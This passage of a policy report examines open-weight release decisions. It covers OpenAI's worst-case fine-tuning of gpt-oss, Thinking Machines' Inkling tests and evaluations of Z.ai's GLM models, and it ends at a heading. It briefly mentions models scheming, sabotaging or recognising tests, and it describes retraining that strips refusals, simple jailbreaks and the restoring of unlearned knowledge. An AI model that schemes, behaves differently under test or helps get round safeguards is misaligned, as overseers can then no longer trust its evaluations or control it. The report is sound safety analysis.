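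The Swiss AI Initiative began describing Apertus more cautiously. In June 2026 it called the model "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" on its website. By the autumn, the corresponding text on its new website described the techniques for opt-outs and privacy without mentioning the Act. The change may only reflect the website's redesign.

Later versions raise a harder legal question. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, so the computing power used for Apertus 1.5 presumably adds to the original total. The larger model could have used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ more operations before reaching the threshold, enough to train on nearly 8 trillion more tokens.

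Apertus 2.0, which the team is already training for release in 2027, could cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to Blick, Schlag has described it as the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. The team estimated that it could repeat the first large training run in about 90 days on 4,096 processors. A run at that pace would reach the threshold in about four and a half months, and Alps has more than twice as many processors. The universities would then lose the exemption and have to meet the full set of safety duties, including reporting serious incidents, even though they cannot monitor copies of the model.

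## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing weights for the worst case before release

The published checks on Evo 2 and Apertus didn't cover what the models could do after further training. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after running a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trained a private copy to be as dangerous as it could to estimate what others could get from the weights. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger company, ran a simpler version of the test on its first model, Inkling. Both concluded that publishing would add little to the risk from models already available to download.

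### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under an Apache 2.0 licence. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 processor time, which would cost about $17 million at the rate of $8.25 an hour in the earlier hosting example. OpenAI tested the larger model, which runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

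Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates measure only the released version, which a determined attacker can change.

OpenAI already had a scale for dangerous abilities, its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. The ordinary gpt-oss fell short of High in all three areas that the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two further questions:

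- Could attackers retrain the model until it reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance what open models in general can do in biology?

The first question depends on how dangerous the model could become in absolute terms, while the second is about marginal risk. OpenAI had a practical reason to focus most on biology, because weeks earlier it had begun treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in that field. It left self-improvement out of the retraining because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to get it to that level.

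### How OpenAI retrained the model

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it.

OpenAI first retrained the model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them and still did well on general tests. It then gave separate copies extra practice in biology and cybersecurity. The biology copy learned to use web searches better. The cybersecurity copy practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the answers. It used its own best training methods, which few real attackers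 would have, and did not release the retrained copies.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its hosted model o3 and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. That inference depends on the earlier judgement of o3 being right and on the tests measuring the abilities that matter.

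### What the retrained model could do

Four of the biology tests had scores from human experts:

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and the experts | Retrained gpt-oss and the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
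| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Clearly better than all three |

The model was good at answering written questions but weaker than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It did worse than o3 on every test except the one on practical knowledge, where it was one point ahead. That lead disappeared when OpenAI tested the final release version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found the retrained model about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search.

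Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, the cybersecurity copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without help. They failed mostly because of general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

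An attacker could keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a program for flaws on their own machine, but would be a problem for anyone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The rule for release was therefore that the model had to stay below High in the worst case and not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI did not apply this rule mechanically. Wallace and colleagues say only that these results "contributed" to the decision, and OpenAI describes its risk judgements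 as holistic, also considering threat models and available safeguards.

### Outside reviewers and a threshold they never saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

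Some of these changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI gave the biology copy more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures and added a troubleshooting test whose procedures were not available online. The reviewers could improve the experiment only because OpenAI consulted them before it was finished.

However, their remit was narrow. According to METR (2025), recommendations had to be about measuring dangerous capabilities, relevant to catastrophic risk, and achievable within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts 9 of those as adopted and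 METR counts 8, perhaps because METR considers one only partly addressed.

OpenAI was asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. This is a serious gap because the result may have depended on a small difference in scores. Before the new troubleshooting test, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score of about 40% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss was well below High or just under it.

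### Inkling's tests

Thinking Machines was young but well funded. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, it raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, before releasing a product. Murati had been at OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2.

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and audio. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing.

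The internal tests came first on its list. One set covered what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. Another covered ordinary misuse, including cases where the model could operate software tools. A third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

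Four outside organisations then tested the model before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke Thinking Machines' rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
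- Apollo Research looked for signs that people might lose control of the model, such as scheming, sabotage, or an ability to recognise when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models. Where the concern was safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

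For the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help with either and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that posed by those models.

Inkling-Small, with 276 billion weights, followed on 30 July. Thinking Machines had previewed it alongside Inkling but held back the weights until testing was complete. The safety section of the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is nearly identical to Inkling's and reaches the same conclusion.

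The smaller model still deserved its own release decision, because it is much easier to run. It scores 40 on a general index of ability, against Inkling's 41, but in compressed form it needs only two of Nvidia's H200 processors, while Inkling needs eight. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility and that models of similar or greater strength in dangerous fields were already downloadable. Its published comparison shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about the same size, matches the smaller model's general score of 40, but the company published no such comparison for dangerous abilities.

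### What the two developers left out

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the test | Skilled, with a budget of a million dollars or more | No description |
| Training to remove refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training in dangerous fields | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | No description |
| Rivals in the dangerous-capability tests | Three open models and o3, all named | "Existing open-weight models" |
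| Scores for dangerous capabilities | Yes | None |
| Result that would have stopped release | High, but with secret thresholds | None |
| Outsiders' work | List of recommendations and responses, plus METR's own account | Brief summary by the company |

The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) measure refusals. On the adversarial part of a test called FORTRESS, where a higher score means better resistance to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, GLM 5.2 scored 71.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. But Thinking Machines itself says that nobody can treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. A determined attacker can remove them, and the company published no scores for what the model can do afterwards.

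The apparent lack of extra training in dangerous fields in the Inkling study may matter less than it seems. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, and that practice in hacking barely helped. Inkling might have behaved the same way, but it is a different model, trained a year later, and removing refusals alone can't establish how much more an attacker would gain from the extra training.

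Thinking Machines also favours widening access in stages, from limited hosted use to monitored public use and then perhaps to open weights. Inkling didn't go through those public stages, because the company released the hosted version and the weights on the same day. The company says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence it should require before each step, and it plans to publish conditions for stopping.

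With $2 billion, Thinking Machines could afford outside testers and a full set of published results, so a lack of money can hardly explain its thin reporting. It is not a small developer in the sense that a university group is, and its case is better evidence of what a rich newcomer chose to publish than of what a developer with little money could publish.

### The marginal-risk argument

Both releases rest on the same argument, which is easier to test when its steps are separate. Let *S* be all the models and other sources that people can already use, and *H*(*S*) the harm to expect from them. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is the difference it makes:

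Δ*H* = *H*(*S* with *m*) − *H*(*S*)

The argument then has four steps:

1. A developer should publish a model if the benefits are greater than Δ*H*.
2. People who want to do harm pick the best tool they can get, so a new model adds harm only if it is more capable than the existing ones, or easier to obtain and use.
3. Tests show that this model is not much better than open models that people already have.
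4. Therefore Δ*H* is small, and fairly modest benefits are enough to justify release.

Inkling is a good case for comparing a new model's dangers with those of models already available. GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% on a hard general-knowledge exam, against Inkling's 29.7%, and did better on all three coding tests in Inkling's model card. If dangerous abilities follow the same order, withholding Inkling would have inconvenienced many legitimate users but hardly any capable attackers. A rule based only on absolute danger could forbid a model that duplicates one already on thousands of computers.

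Step 2 is weaker than it looks because ease of use is hard to measure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk only by test scores, and that other factors, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or run, could also matter. A model that matches its rivals but fits on one processor could give more people access to the same abilities.

### When small steps add up

Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 20 points above today's best open model on some test of hazardous ability, and every developer accepts a release that raises the open-model record by no more than 3 points. Seven releases that each add 3 points would raise the record by 21 points, past the dangerous level, even though each release met the rule. OpenAI's stage-by-stage comparison of GPT-2 models had the same flaw.

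The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still testing the model. SecureBio had compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available, and found gpt-oss generally better. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they competed with the retrained gpt-oss. This strengthened the case that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Its marginal risk had fallen because two other companies had released comparable models. The comparison would have come out the same if either company had skipped its safety tests, so the least careful developer can set the baseline that others use to judge their own releases.

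Developers also use open models to train later ones. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Some of the effects of releasing a model may therefore appear later, in another developer's model.

The best reply is to combine marginal risk with a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's first question sets such a ceiling, since a model that could reach High would fail however small a step it was. In the example, a ceiling at 20 points stops the seventh release. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk for this reason. Thinking Machines agrees that a finding of no advance is "important but not sufficient", but it hasn't published a ceiling. Secret thresholds also weaken this reply, because outsiders can't check that the ceiling has stayed in place. A developer could also compare each new model with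 the open models available on a fixed date, which would show how much the small steps add up to.

Another reply is that no single developer controls the series, so one company's restraint changes little if others will publish anyway. This argument is stronger for a developer that trails the best open models than for one at the front, whose release gives the others a new baseline. It also depends on developers ignoring one another, and most of the groups that copied GPT-2 apparently did not.

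Marginal risk therefore shouldn't be the only test, but it is still useful alongside a fixed ceiling. A harder case would arise if another developer published a model above the ceiling. The next model at that level would exceed the ceiling but pass the marginal risk test. Withholding it would deny attackers very little and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. A developer needs to decide beforehand which test takes priority, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one that allows release.

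### Knowing what rivals can do

A fair comparison requires the developer to know what its rivals' models could do in the worst case. OpenAI didn't know this because it retrained gpt-oss but not the three Chinese models. It also often gave gpt-oss web search when the Chinese models had none.

Wallace and colleagues reply that this error is on the safe side, because giving their own model every advantage makes it look more dangerous relative to the others than it is. If it still scores about level with them, its true relative risk is probably lower. This is convincing, but it depends on the developer putting the most effort into its own model. A developer that tested its own model lightly and compared the result with a rival's best published score would understate the risk. Thinking Machines doesn't describe how it treated the rival models, so outsiders can't tell whether any error in Inkling's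 comparison overstates or understates the risk.

Averages can also hide an important result. The retrained gpt-oss was level with its rivals on most biology tests but clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, and an attacker might need help troubleshooting a failed experiment. OpenAI accepts that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. But every model, including gpt-oss, did worse on that test than a good human expert, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

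All of this assumes that test scores reflect what models can do. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If developers underestimate all models equally, the marginal comparison might still be valid, but the fixed ceiling would no longer be reliable.

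### Which groups gain from a release

The formula for Δ*H* groups together people with very different alternatives, whereas *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates them. A well-funded criminal organisation may be able to steal a similar model or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer who maintains security software may have neither option, so withholding a model could delay the defender more than the attacker.

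In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a steady rate λ while the developer withholds the weights. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to that group, releasing it adds, on average:

*q* · e^(−λ*t*)

Commey sets λ at 0.70 a year for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ, or about 1.4 years for defenders and just over one year for attackers. After one year, release has added 0.50*q* for defenders and 0.39*q* for attackers, if the model is equally useful to both. Casual misusers have almost no other way to get such a model, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly the full *q*.

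In this example, release thus helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps casual misusers most. Whether the outcome is good depends on how much harm each group does with what it gains. Release can also help attackers more than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so release adds 0.82*q* for attackers but only 0.22*q* for defenders.

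Commey is the sole author of this unvalidated model and calls its values "illustrative assumptions". Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The policy rankings also change with the range of values tested. Controlled access ranked best in 7.7% of cases when Commey varied the inputs over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% over wide ones. The example helps show what a developer would need to find out, but developers should not base a real release decision on its numbers.

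The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. In practice, a new open-weight model becomes available to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day, as Kimi K2 did during the gpt-oss review. Once an equally capable model is public, another release adds little for any of these groups, including casual misusers. An equally capable model available only as a hosted service is a weaker substitute, because its owner can still refuse requests and block accounts. The comparison with the three open models is therefore better evidence of gpt-oss's marginal risk than the comparison with o3, which mainly helps establish the absolute level of risk.

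Casual misuse is also a reason to keep refusals in an open model. Commey assumes that skilled attackers will remove refusals but that refusals still deter many people who don't know how to remove them. The effect may not last, since people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and downloading one doesn't require knowing how to remove refusals.

### What a university group could copy

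Several parts of OpenAI's method cost little. Before testing, a university group could write down what kind of attacker it has in mind and what result would stop the release. It could publish both, which would make it more open on this point than either company. It could run its model and a few leading open ones through public tests under the same conditions, then repeat the tests on a version of its model with the refusals removed. It could also send its plan to outside reviewers early enough to change it. The reviewers of gpt-oss had a draft, some background material and an hour of questions. Any group could offer the same, though a small one might struggle to interest organisations like METR.

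Smaller developers can't reproduce other parts of OpenAI's testing. A million dollars buys about 120,000 processor-hours at $8.25 each. OpenAI also had its own training methods, private test questions, and a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. It recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set the human score on ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

A group that spends $5,000 on retraining learns roughly what an attacker with $5,000 could do, but a small developer's attackers don't necessarily have small budgets. This may not matter much for a general-purpose model well behind the best open ones, since an attacker with a million dollars would start from a better model. In that case, the group could rely mostly on the comparison with existing models.

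That shortcut fails for specialised models. A university's model of viruses or proteins might be the best of its kind even if it was cheap to train, so its developers could not point to a stronger public substitute. They would need the expensive test more than the makers of a mediocre chatbot, but would be less able to pay for it. They could hold back the weights until a better-equipped organisation had tried to retrain the model, if one was willing.

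Groups that build on gpt-oss cannot rely on OpenAI's result alone either. METR notes that the test did not cover an actor with more resources than OpenAI assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and then published the new weights. The start-up would have to make its own release decision about a model that might be considerably more capable than the one OpenAI tested.

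## GLM-5.2: outside tests of a Chinese open-weight model and its developer's risk framework

In July 2026, Thinking Machines argued that publishing Inkling would add little risk compared with the open-weight models people already had. One of the strongest of those was GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier. A developer that argues from marginal risk relies on other companies' earlier release decisions, so it matters what anyone knew about GLM-5.2's dangers.

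Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of research at Tsinghua University. It is smaller than the leading American laboratories, but it has trained a model with about 750 billion weights and sells hosted access to its models. It could therefore have kept GLM-5.2 on its own servers, an option BigScience never had.

### How capable the model is

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

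The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It used three sets of tests: short technical tasks, attacks with several stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks. It solved three that required it to chain several steps and change its approach after a first attempt failed.

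In another test, by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 hacking puzzles, more than any other open-weight model. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's software for investigating attacks. With only 59 puzzles, chance could explain a difference of seven, and the software may have contributed too. eWeek concluded that GLM-5.2 was a serious tool for finding flaws, but that the public results did not show it could match Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, at carrying out whole attacks.

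The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that when a model stalls during a long attack, the failure doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. The distinction matters more for a model with downloadable weights than for a hosted one. If planning is the weak point, an attacker with a copy might fix it by writing better software around the model, without further training.

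### What the model refuses

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. SaferAI also compared GLM-5.2 with two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and estimated the gap in ability at such tasks to be a few months.

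Zero refusals is stronger evidence of a low refusal rate when the test includes more tasks. A model that refuses 14% of such requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing none of 20. A model that refuses 3% has about the same chance of refusing none of 100. Either way, the result suggests that GLM-5.2 would rarely refuse requests like SaferAI's.

GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than those of the American models it compared, and allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, and harder to hijack with malicious instructions while it works as an agent. These findings are compatible with SaferAI's, because a jailbreak is only necessary for requests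 that the model would otherwise refuse.

The refusals that do exist are apparently easy to bypass. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that very basic jailbreaks were enough, such as telling the model that the user wanted to protect a company from attack. UK AISI says safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

Test results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. A tester who uses the developer's hosted service is testing the model together with any filters in front of it. The developer can change either the model or the filters between tests, and the tester can't retrain the weights. A score from a hosted service can therefore make a model look safer than the downloadable copy. A finding of no refusals avoids part of this problem, since a filter could only have added refusals, but it doesn't show what retraining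 could add.

Running a private copy gives a more relevant answer but costs more. With each weight stored in 8 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 750 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte H100 processors can hold. Renting ten would cost $82.50 an hour at the rate in the earlier hosting example. A non-profit could afford that for a few days of testing, though a full retraining study would cost far more.

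For some biology tests of Beam, another model from 2026, a second model judged whether each answer was a refusal, independently of whether it was correct (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Without that step, a model that knows the answer but declines to give it gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The distinction is crucial for open-weight models because an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge.

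### Attackers, defenders and the next baseline

SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help. Defenders often need to ask a model the same questions as attackers, such as what a piece of hostile code does, so a model that refuses fewer of these requests is more useful to both. A defender under pressure might therefore choose GLM-5.2 because of the low refusal rate that worried SaferAI's readers.

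Some attackers already had alternatives to GLM-5.2. Axios describes hackers who buy purpose-built malicious models and ready-made jailbreak prompts, which they no longer need if they use GLM-5.2. For them, the release mainly saved money and meant they didn't have to rely on a seller who might cheat them or get caught. People without the contacts to buy such tools probably gained more, as casual misusers do in Commey's model.

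GLM-5.2 also became a point of comparison for later releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam's biology results with those of twelve open models, including GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. On some tests, GLM-5.2 is part of a jury of three models that grades the answers.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

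Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access and an API, and finally released the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and used the permissive MIT licence for the weights. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction on access with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, responded within days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available.

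The two-week delay could let partners use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had it, and their tests could reveal a reason not to publish. But two weeks is short for either. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 more than three weeks after the model came out, and companies that learn of a flaw still have to write a fix and persuade customers to install it. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever its partners found.

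GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and easier to run, so more people can use it. It has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as its predecessor, so in 8-bit form it fits on eight H100 processors, which would cost $66 an hour at the same rental rate.

### A risk framework with Z.ai as co-author

In autumn 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al.). Five of its eight contributors are from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. It adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the measures in that earlier framework assume that the developer can limit access to a model, watch how people use it or withdraw it. The new framework identifies the measures that fail once the weights are public and suggests replacements.

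The framework covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the current frontier. A five-person team with an ordinary language model would fall outside it, and so would most university projects. For models within its scope, it sets out six stages:

1. **Risk identification**: listing the ways in which publishing the weights could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. **Risk thresholds**: deciding which outcomes are unacceptable and which early signs call for stronger measures.
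3. **Risk analysis**: testing the model, and versions that others might make from it, for those signs.
4. **Risk evaluation**: placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how the developer may release it.
5. **Risk mitigation**: reducing the risk, mostly before release.
6. **Risk governance**: deciding who is responsible inside the company and among the platforms and businesses that pass the model on.

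### Four dimensions and a lower trigger

Tse and colleagues judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by considering four factors together. The deployment environment is where and under what rules people run the model. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm through it, including mistakes and unexpected behaviour. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through good computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

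The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth how much a society can absorb. With *E*, *T*, *C* and *R* for the four dimensions, a release crosses the threshold when

danger(*E*, *T*, *C*) > *R*

Publishing the weights raises *E* because anyone can run the model anywhere, without supervision. It raises *T* because the developer can't choose who uses the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They stress that these groups help one another. For example, a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. *C* also has to be higher than the released model's test scores suggest, because it must reflect the most that a well-resourced group could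 get out of the weights.

When *E* and *T* are higher, less capability is enough to cross the threshold. Suppose criminals ask a hosted model for help with an attack 1,000 times, and the host blocks 900 of the requests. If the criminals have the weights, no requests are blocked, so ten times as many succeed. To keep the total harm the same, the developer would have to publish a model whose help does a tenth as much damage per request. If the host had blocked only half of the requests, the published model's help would have to do half as much damage.

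These numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues give none of their own. They say triggers for open weights should be more conservative, but they don't say by how much. They also concede that hosted models are less secure than the comparison implies, because customers who fine-tune a model through an API can override its safeguards.

Resilience is the most debatable of the four dimensions. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can raise it by giving defenders a tool they can adapt and run themselves, as Hugging Face did. They suggest that capability thresholds might rise as communities get better at finding threats. That is reasonable if defences improve, but a company that wants to publish could always claim that they have. Tse and colleagues also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a download is available in every country on the same day, so a developer would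 need to consider the hospitals and power companies with the weakest defences rather than the average ones.

### What the framework asks before and after release

Most of the work Tse and colleagues recommend comes before release, starting before training. They recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data and cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that this protection is durable. They also ask developers to predict the "safety gap", which is how much more dangerous ability a model has without its safeguards. In other research this gap grew with model size, so developers should consider it when choosing how large a model to train. For GLM-5.2 the gap may be small in the areas SaferAI tested, because the model hardly refuses requests there and removing its refusals would change little.

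Tse and colleagues consider a worst-case fine-tuning test necessary once the model exists, because ordinary tests show only the least that an attacker could achieve. They want auditors to have full access to the weights, and they want the developer to try other forms of tampering, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another. They give good reasons for distrusting safeguards added after training. By training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, researchers have restored knowledge it had supposedly unlearned. An attacker who needs harmful examples for retraining can sometimes get the model to write them.

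The developer then compares the model with existing tools and repeats the affected tests whenever it changes the training data, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the form of release. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This saves effort, but as closed models improve, a given level of hacking ability falls further behind the frontier and receives lighter checks, though it is no less dangerous to a company that hasn't patched its software. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to periodically review how much risk their successive releases have added in total.

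The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | How the developer may release the model |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights with documentation, if the risk is acceptable even for versions that others have modified to be harmful |
| Yellow | Release in stages, to vetted researchers, by gated download, or through an API while tests of the weights continue |
| Red | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

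The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Vetting and hosted access reduce risk only while they last. If the last stage is an unrestricted download, as with GLM-5.3, the model should qualify for the green zone by then, either because the developer has learned something reassuring or because defences have improved. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. They describe the order of access, but not a retraining test or any result that moved the model from one zone to another. Z.ai employees helped write the framework, so the example is the company's favourable account of its own decision.

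After release, the developer can do little except watch for signs of misuse. It can track modified versions on public hosting sites, study how people abuse similar hosted models, and share warnings with other companies. Hidden marks in the weights or the output might help trace a copy, though a determined user can remove them. Tse and colleagues therefore assign much of the remaining work to hosting platforms and to businesses that build on the model. If a model turns out after publication to belong in the red zone, they can only recommend that everyone else prepare for it.

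### Why loss of control is missing

The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with offering the same model as a closed product. They promise to include the risk if such evidence appears.

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A model that pursues goals of its own might do so on anyone's servers, and outside researchers with the weights could be the first to notice. But a company that keeps a model on its own servers can shut it down everywhere, which nobody can do once the weights are published. No incident is needed to prove this, because downloaded copies are outside the developer's control. Other developers have treated the risk as relevant to their own models. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming and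 sabotage, and Beam's developers assessed loss of control alongside biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking.

Tse and colleagues do adopt the general framework's red lines, which include loss of control, and they ask developers to disclose whether anyone monitors a model's internal reasoning for signs of deception. A developer that follows the framework closely would therefore have a limit for this risk, but no guidance on how open weights affect it.

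### Whether it binds Z.ai

The framework consists of recommendations. It doesn't commit Z.ai to applying the six stages to its next model, name anyone at the company who could stop a release, or provide for outside checks. It contains no numerical thresholds, refers readers to the general framework for its red lines, and asks developers to combine the four dimensions in a "holistic judgment". Two developers could therefore apply it to the same model in good faith and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI also described its decision on gpt-oss as holistic, but it had a defined level, High, that would have counted against release, although it kept the exact scores secret.

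The framework would still help anyone who wants to hold Z.ai to its own advice. It calls worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary for open-weight releases near the frontier, so critics could cite it if Z.ai releases its next such model without publishing results from one.

### Commercial need, national policy and staff

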